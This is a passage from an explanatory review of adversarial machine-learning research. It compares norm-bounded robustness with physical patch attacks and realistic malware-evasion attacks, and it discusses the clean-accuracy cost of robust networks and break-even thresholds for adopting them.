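| L1 (Jiang's network) | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ together (Maini's network) | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| L0 (Zhong's two networks) | 0.0 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 7.4 | 0.0 |

L∞ training now carries over well to L2 changes at these budgets. This fits the geometry, since an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a thumbnail moves each value by only about two brightness steps, well within the L∞ budget. L1 changes can be concentrated on a few values, and against these the L∞-trained networks still fail on at least 84% of images. The networks trained on L0 changes are even more specialised. One of them ranks first of the 20 against L0 changes but fails on every image against L∞ changes.

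Two of the networks are unusually easy to compare cleanly because the same researchers trained the same type of network on L∞ changes and on L2 changes. The L2 version was 13 points less accurate under L∞ attack, but 12 points more accurate under L2 attack and 39 points more accurate under L1 attack. A company that chose between them by L∞ accuracy, the most common measure, would pick the L∞ version, which is 4.4% accurate under L1 attack.

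In all three norms, the L2 version also beat the network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ together. This suggests that other improvements in training can matter as much as the choice of changes to train on. It doesn't prove that joint training is a mistake, because the two networks come from different research groups.

Results on ImageNet are more encouraging for norm-based research. All ten networks were trained on L∞ changes, and three ranked near the top in all four norms. The best scored 51% in L∞, 41% under an L1 budget of 40, and 31% under an L2 budget of 3.0. Robustness can therefore extend beyond the norm used in training, but the L∞ score doesn't reliably predict when it will. Two networks with L∞ accuracies of 45% and 46% scored 8% and 36% in L1, though not necessarily in that order.

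These figures may still be too favourable, because Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, which can miss errors in a network that masks its gradients. They also tested only norm-bounded changes, so even the networks that did well in all four norms might fail on rotated pictures.

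## Physical attacks and malware as tests of norm-based defences

Rotations and cross-norm attacks are convenient for testing image classifiers, but people who attack real systems have to use physical objects or files that still function. If hardening a model against norm-bounded changes also protected it against these attacks, it would matter much less that the norm ball is a poor model of real attackers. Researchers have tested whether it does on faces, road signs, PDF files, network traffic and Windows programs, and the results vary.

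### Spectacle frames and stickers

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tests two well-known physical attacks against the two leading norm-based defences, adversarial training and randomized smoothing. One attack uses patterned spectacle frames to fool face recognition, and the other uses a few small stickers on a stop sign. Both attacks fix the area to be covered in advance, then use the network's gradient to choose the colours inside it, without restricting each pixel to a small change.

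The researchers pasted the frames and stickers onto digital photographs and never printed them. Printing, distance and camera angle would normally weaken such a pattern, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound on a defence's performance against the physical object.

The face recogniser told ten people apart and correctly identified 98.9% of 470 unaltered test photographs. The frames covered 6.5% of each picture. Against strong versions of the attack, the best adversarially trained network, trained with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps, was right less than 40% of the time. Networks trained on gradually larger budgets, up to 32 steps, did better on unaltered faces but worse under attack. The smoothed networks scored below 20% even against fairly weak attacks, and often close to zero against strong ones.

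Norm-based defences helped more with road signs. Stickers cut an ordinary network's accuracy on 40 images of stop signs from 100% to 25%. With the stickers, the best adversarially trained network was 42.5% accurate and the best smoothed one 62.5%. The sample is so small that the gap between the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one is seven images.

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for these weak results. Norm-bounded training might have been too difficult to make the networks robust to anything, or it might have worked but prepared them for the wrong attack. They tested this by attacking the smoothed networks and the gradually trained ones with the kinds of change each had been trained on. One face recogniser scored 73.6% under L∞ changes of 8 steps, where an ordinary network scored zero. A smoothed one scored 83% under L2 changes of length 3, against 3% for the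 ordinary network. The training had worked against the changes it was designed for, which points to a mismatched threat model. The check didn't include the network that had done best against the frames, but the other results are enough to show that a network can be robust to norm-bounded changes and still fail against a pair of glasses.

A rough calculation shows the size of the mismatch. The frames cover about 9,800 of the 150,528 numbers in a face photograph. If the pattern typically changes each of those numbers by 100 brightness steps, its L2 length would be about 39, thirteen times the largest L2 change in the check. Its L∞ size would be at least 100 steps, compared with the 8 used to train the defence.

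### Training on occlusions

Wu and colleagues then designed a defence by starting from what the attacker does. Frames, stickers and printed patches all cover part of the picture, and an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep them fairly small. The researchers reduced this to a simple model, in which the attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern. They search for the worst rectangle in two steps:

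1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image a few pixels at a time, and keep the position where the network's loss is highest.
2. Leave the rectangle there and use PGD to find the most damaging pattern inside it.

Trying every position for the rectangle is slow, so a faster version uses the gradient to shortlist the 10 or 30 most sensitive positions. Adversarial training then proceeds as usual, but on images with these rectangles instead of norm-bounded perturbations. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face photograph and 5% of a road sign.

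The resulting networks were much more robust to the spectacle frames, even though nobody had shown them any frames in training. On the stop signs, accuracy under the sticker attack rose to 90.5%, or 84% with the cheaper search. Wu and colleagues also tested a square patch whose pattern pushes the network towards one particular wrong answer wherever it appears. The table shows the percentage of faces that each network named correctly as the patch grew:

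| Network | No patch | 5% of the image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Adversarially trained (L∞) | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Smoothed | 98.8 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 33.8 | 24.7 | 16.0 |
| Occlusion-trained | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |

Both norm-based defences did worse against the smallest patch than no defence did. This may be specific to faces, because L∞ training helped at every patch size on road signs.

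Occlusion training also has limits. It still worked against patches one and a half times as large as its training rectangles, but its accuracy collapsed as patches grew from 20% to 25% of the image. It lowered accuracy on signs of all kinds without stickers from 98.7% to 92.5%, or to 95.8% with the search that needs less computation. The defence also has no proof of robustness. All three attacks tested cover part of the image, as the training rectangles did, so the results don't show what would happen if someone changed the lighting.

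An attacker doesn't need a computed pattern. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) put ordinary decorative stickers on people's faces and searched only for the best position and angle, using only the scores the recogniser returned. In the most successful case, the recogniser got 98.46% of video frames wrong while the person moved their head. Occlusion training might help, since its first step is also a search for the worst place to put a plain shape, but this would need separate testing.

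### Simulated and printed patches

The better a pattern survives printing, the better digital results predict how well a physical attack will work. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured this for patches meant to stop two object detectors from detecting objects. On clean images, the detectors' average confidence was 0.96 and 0.98. Patches added digitally lowered it to 0.55 and 0.77, but the same patches lowered it only to 0.88 and 0.93 when printed. For patches like these, a digital test makes a defence look much weaker than it would be against a physical attack.

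However, attackers can prepare a pattern for printing and changing viewing conditions, commonly by optimising it over many simulated angles, distances and brightness levels at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports patches that kept their effect after printing and in real scenes, and that also worked in digital tests on detectors they had not been optimised for. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that even physical tests can mislead, because researchers can photograph a patch from only a limited number of positions. It rebuilds a real scene on a computer and varies the viewing conditions around one fixed patch. Until researchers test more defences in these ways, Wu and colleagues' figures are best read as a comparison between defences, not as a forecast of how often an altered stop sign would fool a car.

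### Malicious PDF files

Two of the same researchers had earlier found a case where norm-based hardening worked well. Like network-intrusion systems, many malware detectors classify a list of features, and norm-based attacks change that list directly. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) and *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describe the same problem that hampers attacks on network traffic. An altered list may not match any working program, and an edit to a real program can change other features as a side effect. Attacks on feature lists are still attractive for training because they are fast and easy to express mathematically.

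In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) hardened detectors of malicious PDF files in this way and then attacked them with EvadeML, a program that edits real files. It deletes, inserts and swaps parts of a malicious PDF at random, runs each variant on an isolated machine to check that it still does harm, and keeps editing the most promising ones.

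The attack used for hardening never touches a file. Let xM be the malicious file's feature list and f(x) the detector's suspicion score. The attack looks for the list x that minimises

f(x) + λ · ‖x − xM‖2²

In most of the detectors, every feature is binary, so the squared L2 norm of a change is the number of features changed. With λ at 0.005, changing 200 features adds the same penalty as one point of suspicion, which is generous compared with the tiny budgets in image research.

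The table gives the number of malicious test files, out of 100, that EvadeML could not disguise:

| Detector | Evidence it uses | No hardening | Norm-based hardening | Norm-based, with essential features fixed | Hardening on EvadeML itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | Structure of the file | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | Structure of the file | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | Content and metadata | 2 | 100 | Not applicable | 96 |
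| PDFRate, yes-or-no | Content and metadata | 100 | 100 | 100 | Not needed |

Norm-based hardening worked slightly better than training against EvadeML for the numerical version of PDFRate. But when it was applied to the two detectors that look at a file's structure, EvadeML could still disguise about a third of the files.

Tong and colleagues attributed much of this gap to the norm-based attack's ability to delete features that the malware needs. A PDF that runs a harmful script when opened has to contain a path to that script, so a feature list without the path describes a file that no longer works as an attack. Their algorithm for finding such features identified 8 out of 6,087 for SL2013 and 7 out of 961 for Hidost. Forbidding the attack to change them closed most of the gap for one detector and all of it for the other. A shortcut, forbidding changes only to the features that mention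 JavaScript, worked perfectly for SL2013 but left Hidost at 53.

### Botnets, text and Windows programs

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked the same question in three fields. A positive answer would save computing time. PGD needed about 0.002 seconds to produce an altered feature list for a Windows program, while AIMED, which edits the actual program and checks that it still works, needed 45 seconds.

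Training on unrealistic attacks protected detectors of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, against a realistic one. The researchers trained the detectors on PGD changes to traffic features, none of which followed the rules that constrain real traffic. They then tested them with FENCE, an attack that keeps related features consistent, so that a change in the number of packets also changes the number of bytes. Detectors without PGD training caught between 0% and 85% of the disguised traffic, depending on the dataset. Detectors with it caught all of the disguised traffic on all three datasets.

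Norm-based training gave a Windows malware detector almost no extra protection against programs altered by AIMED. The detector caught 76.3% of them before retraining and 76.8% after retraining on PGD examples, and using four times as many examples made no difference. Retraining on AIMED's own output raised the rate to 95.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to norm-based training because the detector was a random forest, which has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the researchers had to compute the PGD examples on a substitute network.

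The results for text fell in between. The simpler attack replaced letters within words, as in "pKorly" for "poorly", which isn't norm-bounded in the usual sense. The realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. On film reviews, a classifier without hardening correctly classified 5.5% of the synonym attacks, compared with 9.3% for one trained on misspellings and 17.7% for one trained on synonyms.

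More recent work on malware has mostly been discouraging. Berger (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, found that Android detectors retrained on altered feature lists were less effective, or completely ineffective, against altered apps. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a Windows detector that classifies programs by turning them into pictures. PGD fooled the undefended detector every time, while MalGuise, which reroutes a program's function calls through added code without changing what the program does, fooled it 13% of the time. The best L∞ training cut PGD's success to a few per cent but gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. At two of the three false-alarm rates tested, nearly all L∞-trained versions did no better than the undefended detector, and some did worse.

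### A budget the attacker need not respect

Magika, the model that Gmail used to identify attachments, is a useful case because the real attack was small in the L0 norm, which here counts altered bytes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training before they settled on the secret key. They trained private versions of Magika on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes, using attacks computed on the public version. The training helped against attacks within that limit, but the attack success rate climbed to nearly 100% when the attacker changed more bytes.

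A larger budget would not have been practical, because accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% without adversarial training to 97% with a budget of 10 bytes and below 90% with a budget of 15. Yet in most common file formats, attackers can rewrite over 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes without breaking the file, for instance by using comments and unused fields.

Nasr and colleagues explain that the number of altered bytes means little for malicious files because nobody judges them by how they look. A thousand altered bytes inside a comment are no more conspicuous than ten. They still report byte counts to compare defences, which seems sensible even though the norm doesn't describe the attacker.

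### Why protection carries over in some cases

The botnet result is less surprising given that Dyrmishi and colleagues gave PGD and FENCE the same L2 budget of 12. The realistic attack therefore searched inside the ball that the detector had trained on, so the set-inclusion argument favours the defender here. For the same reason, the perfect score does not show how the detector would perform against a botnet operator who is willing to change the traffic more.

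Most of the failures involve attacks that go far outside the norm ball. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how far each attack moved a file, relative to the distance from that file to the nearest harmless one. On Windows malware, this ratio averaged 0.02 for PGD and 42 for AIMED, although a few extreme files may have inflated the second figure. The spectacle frames also go far outside the ball.

The direction of an attack's changes matters as well as their size, because training on an attack that takes little compute can protect the wrong features. The researchers compared the directions in which the attacks moved each example, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. PGD and FENCE scored between 0.88 and 0.97, and both made their largest changes to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. PGD and AIMED scored 0.39. Misspellings and synonyms scored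 about 0.9 and moved sentences equally far, yet training on misspellings helped only partly. The synonym attacks were spread more widely, so training on misspellings probably missed many of the model's weaknesses.

The PDF results fit this explanation reasonably well. The norm-based attack could make large changes, which is probably why it helped at all, and it helped more once it no longer used them on files that couldn't do any harm. Li and colleagues give a similar reason for their negative result, which is that PGD slightly changes every pixel in the image of the program, while MalGuise changes a few places a lot. They conclude that robustness is a property of a model paired with a threat, not of the model alone. These explanations all came after the results, so they are better treated as things to check before choosing a defence than as a rule that predicts when one will work.

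The malware experiments also bear on whether norm robustness is necessary. After Li and colleagues trained some detectors on MalGuise's output, MalGuise succeeded against them only about 3% to 5% of the time, although PGD still fooled them every time. PGD's success isn't in itself a security breach, since the altered images may not match any working program. Similarly, the binary version of PDFRate resisted EvadeML completely before anyone hardened it, although the norm-based attack could still find errors in it.

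### Hardening against the realistic attack

If norm-based training is so unreliable, the obvious alternative is to train on the attack one expects. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, give a general recipe. They replace x + δ with h(x; δ), where h is any manipulation that suits the application and δ its settings, and then

maximise L(h(x; δ), y) over all δ with g(δ) ≤ ε

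where g is whatever measure of size makes sense for that manipulation. If h rotates a picture, δ is just the angle. If h adds δ to the picture and g is an Lp norm, the result is the usual norm ball. Occlusion training fits the same formula, with the rectangle's position and pattern as δ.

But training against one particular attack can leave a detector vulnerable to others. Tong and colleagues tested their PDF detectors against several other attacks. MalGAN, which only adds features to a malicious file, got past most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time, while the norm-trained ones with fixed essential features caught every file. The researchers simulated MalGAN on feature lists, but its additions are easy to make in a real PDF. Another attack rewrote telltale keywords as numerical codes that the detector failed to read. The EvadeML-trained version of numerical PDFRate caught only 30%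 of these files, while the norm-trained version caught all of them. Training against an abstract attack with a generous budget seems to have covered more of what real attackers might try than training against one realistic program.

Berger's results are more favourable to realistic training, since training against one attack on real apps sometimes protected against others. But even training on the exact attack a detector will face may not be enough. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which introduced MalGuise, retrained three Windows detectors on MalGuise's own output, and the attack still succeeded between 51% and 83% of the time. Li and colleagues reported much better figures, but their detector had resisted 87% of the attacks to begin with.

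A defender can prove that a detector is robust to a whole class of permitted edits, rather than relying on results against one attack program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) takes this approach. If the permitted edits can only add features, and adding a feature never lowers the detector's suspicion score, then no sequence of permitted edits can make a detected program look harmless, however many bytes it changes. The guarantee has no ε, but it depends on having listed the right edits. It does not cover an attacker who finds a way to remove a feature without breaking the program.

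## The cost of norm robustness in ordinary errors

Training a model against an attack usually causes it to make more errors on unaltered inputs, as happened with the occlusion-trained road-sign classifier and the retrained versions of Magika. These errors annoy honest users, and attackers can exploit them.

### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs, like those in a test set, until the model gets one wrong. The attack requires no skill or knowledge of the model, and it eventually works against any model that makes errors on ordinary inputs, including every defence they surveyed. They cite eleven papers whose defences increased the error rate on unaltered test images, which made the models more vulnerable to this attack.

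Their example is "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. People posted pictures on Twitter that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These people presumably knew little about machine learning, and they didn't limit themselves to small changes to an image. But the posts don't show how often the app fails, because few people post pictures that it classified correctly.

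If a model misclassifies a share e of ordinary inputs, an attacker who draws them at random needs 1/e tries on average to find an error. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − e)^n. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary network that Bunzel lists misclassifies 0.5% of unaltered images, and the most norm-robust one misclassifies 6.4%.

| | Ordinary network (0.5% errors) | Norm-robust network (6.4% errors) |
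|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on the first try | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Average number of tries | 200 | 16 |
| Tries for an even chance | 139 | 11 |
| Tries for a 95% chance | 598 | 46 |

If a website banned each account after one failed upload, the attacker would use up about 200 accounts against the ordinary network and only 16 against the robust one. Part of this difference probably comes from the networks' designs and training data, not from robustness itself.

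Submitting unmodified inputs until one is misclassified suits attackers who don't care which input gets through. A troll who wants to post any objectionable picture on a social media site can keep trying new ones, but the attack fails for someone who wants to post one particular picture if the filter recognises it.

The kind of error a defence adds also matters. A filter that blocks more holiday photographs has lower clean accuracy, but it doesn't help the troll. Gilmer and colleagues note a similar asymmetry in spam filtering, where losing an important email is worse than letting one spam message through. They still advise researchers to assume that a higher test error makes a system less secure. This is a sensible default when a paper reports only overall accuracy, but a breakdown of errors by category could show that the assumption is wrong.

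An attacker can also search for ordinary-looking errors instead of waiting for them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to find pictures on which two norm-robust ImageNet networks gave different answers. They adjusted the generator's inputs using only the networks' output probabilities, without gradients, and the pictures did not have to stay close to an original. They made 1,008 such pictures, including some that one network called a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two answers, and an individual's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time. When people agree on what a picture shows, at least one of the networks must be wrong.

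Each search could take up to 11,000 generated pictures, so a site that limits queries would stop an attacker who didn't have a copy of the model. The study shows that even the most norm-robust networks make such errors. It didn't test ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training makes the errors more common.

### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about which errors matter, and the 2018 paper presents his view in a separate subsection. The others thought a model that makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the volume is usually irrelevant, and that in security it matters more whether an attacker can easily find an error, whether the same input fools other models, and whether the attack works repeatedly.

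His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces exactly one altered image for a given image and budget. The altered versions of all the images in a test set are isolated points that occupy no volume, so random guessing would practically never hit one. But an attacker with the model's gradient can compute one in a single step, and most undefended models misclassify it.

Some of his co-authors' evidence supports him. They cite earlier work on an artificial dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one input in 100 million. Against such a model, the test set attack would take more than 100 million tries on average. A low error rate therefore does little to stop an attacker who can search for errors, though it protects well against one who guesses.

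The test set attack remains a problem when attackers can't search, for example because the model is hidden and queries are strictly limited. The two views therefore apply to different attackers, and the attacker's choice of image matters in both. Suppose someone has a copy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network, which still fails on about a quarter of images under attack. A troll with a large collection of pictures would find one that works after privately testing about four. Someone with only one picture to post would fail about three times in four, so norm robustness helps the defender much more in that case.

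Goodfellow also argued that researchers should test models under conditions close to those of actual use. A model's accuracy in use usually falls between its clean accuracy, measured with no attacker present, and its robust accuracy, measured with every input coming from an attacker. The choice between a robust model and an ordinary one should therefore depend on how often attackers are likely to appear.

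### The break-even rule

Suppose that a share q of inputs comes from attackers who use the attack with which researchers measured robust accuracy, and that the rest are ordinary. A model with clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r is then correct on a share

(1 − q) · c + q · r

of all inputs. Let L be the clean accuracy that a company loses by switching to a robust model, and G the robust accuracy that it gains. The switch costs (1 − q) · L and brings in q · G, so the robust model is better when

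q > L / (L + G)

For example, a model that loses 5 points of clean accuracy and gains 45 points of robust accuracy is worth having if more than 10% of inputs come from such attackers. The simpler rule of Raff and colleagues, z = A · p, is a special case of this one.

Only attackers who use that attack count towards q. A phisher who deletes a logo doesn't count. Neither does a troll who submits unaltered pictures, which belong with the ordinary inputs, where the robust model is worse. In most systems q will therefore be smaller than the share of hostile inputs, and it may be much smaller, because people have rarely recorded optimised attacks.

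The threshold is lower, however, when a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error. If it does k times as much harm, the threshold becomes L / (L + k · G). In the example above, raising k from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold from 10% to about 1.1%.

### A threshold from 2018

Goodfellow pointed to a defence he had helped develop. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, and added a penalty when the two versions of an image received different logits, the raw scores a classifier gives each category before it picks the highest. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, they reported a robust accuracy of 27.9%. An ordinary network reached 0.7%, and one with adversarial training but without the penalty reached 3.9%.

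In a graph that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced from this work, the break-even point was an attacker share of 7.1%. Above that share, logit pairing was a better choice than an undefended network. Since logit pairing gained 27.2 points, this break-even point implies a loss of only about two points of clean accuracy. The network with adversarial training alone was not the best choice at any share of attackers. It gained only 3.2 points, so losing even a quarter of a point of clean accuracy would have put its break-even point above 7.1%.

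The graph relied on a ten-step attack. In the same month that Gilmer and colleagues released their paper, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the published network with up to 1,000 steps of PGD. The network's accuracy fell to 0.6%, and it gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 98.6% of the time. Logit pairing had made the loss bumpier around each image, so the attack needed more steps, but the network was no more robust than an ordinary one.

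If G is zero, L / (L + G) equals one, so the robust model has no advantage even if every input comes from an attacker. The 7.1% threshold therefore held only for attackers who stopped after ten steps. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the published network but said their own figures came from other networks, which they hadn't released.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own versions and attacked them with many settings and starting points. The table shows their results for logit pairing combined with adversarial training, and the break-even share calculated from those results. Each pair of figures shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under the strongest PGD attack, in per cent.

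| Images | Ordinary network | With logit pairing | Break-even share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 89.9 | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0 / 0.0 | 70.4 / 10.5 | 54.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.0 / 0.4 | 45.2 / 13.5 | 37.3% |

Logit pairing provided some robustness here, but outside MNIST it would be a net benefit only if more than a third of all inputs came from attackers. These thresholds are unusually high because the perturbation limit for the photographs was 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

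The break-even share depends heavily on the attack used to test the network. Logit squeezing, a related method that penalises large logits, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 points. The network's accuracy was 27.0% under PGD's default settings, which gives a break-even share of 4.6%. Under the strongest attack, accuracy fell to 1.7% and the share rose to 43%. Even the 43% figure is uncertain, because Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images, so the loss in clean accuracy amounts to only 13 images.

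### The cost in current networks

Robust accuracy is more trustworthy now that most researchers measure it with AutoAttack. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison covers 186 robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard and adds the accuracy of ordinary networks, which robustness papers seldom report. The next table applies the break-even rule to the most robust network in each group, assuming that ordinary networks always fail under attack, which is close to what Mosbach and colleagues found. Losses are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

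| Images and budget | Best ordinary network, clean | Most robust network, clean | Most robust network, under attack | Loss | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 99.50 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 4.0 | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 99.50 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 5.9 | 7.3% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 91.00 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 12.2 | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 96.08 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 21.0 | 31.9% |

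The second row is close to the earlier 7.1%, but this time the robustness has survived strong attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the thresholds for CIFAR-10 under L∞ attack and for ImageNet fall to 0.8% and 1.9%. A bank or an upload filter could plausibly face that many attackers, though few of them may use norm-bounded changes.

All the robust networks in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024 or earlier, but networks of this generation are still the standard for robust image classification. Reznik and colleagues chose four of them for their study in November 2026, and the best scored 79.7% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 62.3% under attack. Other researchers have reported higher robust accuracy from very large networks trained on web-scale data, so the leaderboard may understate what is possible.

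The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks has shrunk on ImageNet. In 2020, robust networks were on average 30 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary network of the time. By 2024 the gap was just under 14 points. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 15 points in 2020 to about 6 in 2023, then rose to 8 in 2024. These averages depend on which networks researchers happened to submit each year, so small changes mean little.

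Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary one exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs or learn from far more data. Training the same network both ways is a fairer test. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this with three ImageNet networks and found a loss of about 10 points. The 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. Against a typical ordinary counterpart with 83.1% accuracy, the most robust network would lose 4.3 points, and its break-even share would be 6.5%.

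But comparing robust and ordinary networks of the same design can also understate how much accuracy robustness sacrifices. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' ImageNet accuracies from versions trained with their original recipes, although better recipes now exist. One robust network beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points, possibly because it was trained with newer methods. A company deciding what to deploy should compare the robust network with the best ordinary one it could run.

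### Whether the cost is unavoidable

Mangal and colleagues hold that a classifier can be accurate, robust and easy to certify all at once if images with different labels are far enough apart. They therefore reject the general claim, made by some researchers, that a model must give up accuracy to become robust.

The argument is short. Suppose that any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, and consider a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest genuine image:

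1. An attacker takes a picture of a cat and moves it by at most ε.
2. The altered picture is within ε of a genuine cat.
3. Every genuine picture of something else was more than 2ε from the original, so it is still more than ε from the altered one.
4. The nearest genuine image is therefore a cat, and the classifier is right.

This classifier makes no errors on genuine images or inside the norm balls around them. It is also simple to certify. Each input gets a score equal to half the amount by which its distance to the nearest picture of anything else exceeds its distance to the nearest cat. The score changes by no more than the input does, so a cat with a score above ε keeps its label under any change of up to ε. Mangal and colleagues favour training networks whose outputs have the same kind of limit on how fast they can change, known as a Lipschitz bound.

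Whether classes are far enough apart depends on the norm and the budget. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two images can differ by more than 1 in the L∞ norm, so classes are never far enough apart at a budget of 0.5. Mosbach and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 raised accuracy under attack from zero to 88% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. Photographs are harder because some labels are ambiguous. Two people could reasonably give different labels to a picture of a dog and a tennis ball, and distance can't separate those labels.

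The larger difficulty is learning such a classifier. The proof assumes that the classifier can measure the distance to every genuine image, including images nobody has taken yet. A real network has only its training images and must interpolate between them. The proof therefore shows that norm robustness doesn't inevitably increase ordinary errors, but not that any known training method can avoid the increase.

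Better training can reduce the number of ordinary errors that robust networks make. *Robust Alignment* (2026) presents a method that raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It compares the method with other forms of adversarial training, so it doesn't show that robust networks are now as accurate as ordinary ones on clean images. Clean and robust accuracy also rose together among the four networks that Reznik and colleagues used, from 71.0% and 42.2% for the weakest to 79.7% and 62.3% for the strongest. A company that already needs a robust model may be able to reduce both kinds of error by choosing a better one, though it would still make fewer ordinary errors with an undefended model.

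## Whether norm-based research misdirects security work

Robust networks make extra errors, which is a problem for the people who run them. Gilmer and colleagues also worried about harm to research, because they believed that people who wanted to make systems secure were working on an artificial game. The game began as an easy way to evaluate classifiers, and much of the disagreement is about whether it was ever meant to be more than that.

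### The origins of the norm ball

To test a classifier on an unusual input, a researcher has to know the right answer, but asking people to label every image that an attack program produces is slow and expensive. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a keynote lecture, explains how the 2014 panda paper avoided this. If a photograph shows a panda, any image close enough to it also shows a panda, so a program can give all of those images the same label and grade the classifier's answers without human help.

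Goodfellow wants researchers to make the perturbation budget as large as they can without changing what the image shows, so that the test covers as many inputs as possible. He calls it a common misconception that the budget was meant to keep the changes invisible.

This also explains the preference for the L∞ norm. Goodfellow took a handwritten 4, added random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel, and measured how far the noisy copy was from the original. He compared this with the distance between the two closest images of different digits, leaving out 1s because many of them look like 7s.

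| Norm | From the 4 to its noisy copy | Between the closest two different digits |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 784 | 63 |
| L1 | 116.0 | 19.9 |
| L2 | 4.8 | 2.83 |
| L∞ | 0.3 | 0.76 |

An L2 ball just large enough to include the noisy copy would also reach from one particular 4 to a 9, and the program would then treat "4" as the correct label for that 9. L0 and L1 have the same problem here, but L∞ doesn't. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 do better in other examples, and that a test for malware should use code changes that preserve the code's function.

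The lecture compares the norm ball to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. The problem was clear and difficult, so it suited basic research, but it was "not a current, applied security problem". Goodfellow had hoped that something simple, perhaps a network that represents its own uncertainty, would solve it and also do well outside the ball. Instead, the best results came from training networks directly to score well on the problem.

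Goodfellow suggested looking for indirect methods, such as logit squeezing, that improve the Lp robustness score without training on it. These seemed more likely to work against other kinds of attack. But when Mosbach and colleagues used stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, logit squeezing barely worked even inside the Lp ball, so researchers who trained directly on the score were not simply choosing the easier method.

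### The charge and what it would take to prove it

Gilmer and colleagues regarded Lp-norm robustness as a toy problem whose solutions had not carried over to other problems. Robustness was also so hard to compute that other researchers had already refuted 18 defences. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that both used the standard rules to secure a real system and examined what its attackers could do. Yet many papers described small perturbations as a major security concern.

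They asked authors either to start from a realistic attacker or to give another reason for studying small changes. Their model for the first approach was a study of spam filtering. The researchers found that spammers were misspelling telltale words to get past filters, and built a classifier that resisted this trick. The classifier still made errors in the worst case, but it was useful against the spam of its day.

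To show that norm-based research misdirects security work, the critics would need evidence that it displaced better work. Mangal and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers would have posted more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024, although not all of these concern norm balls. They concede that the practical impact is unclear and that few organisations have adopted certified defences.

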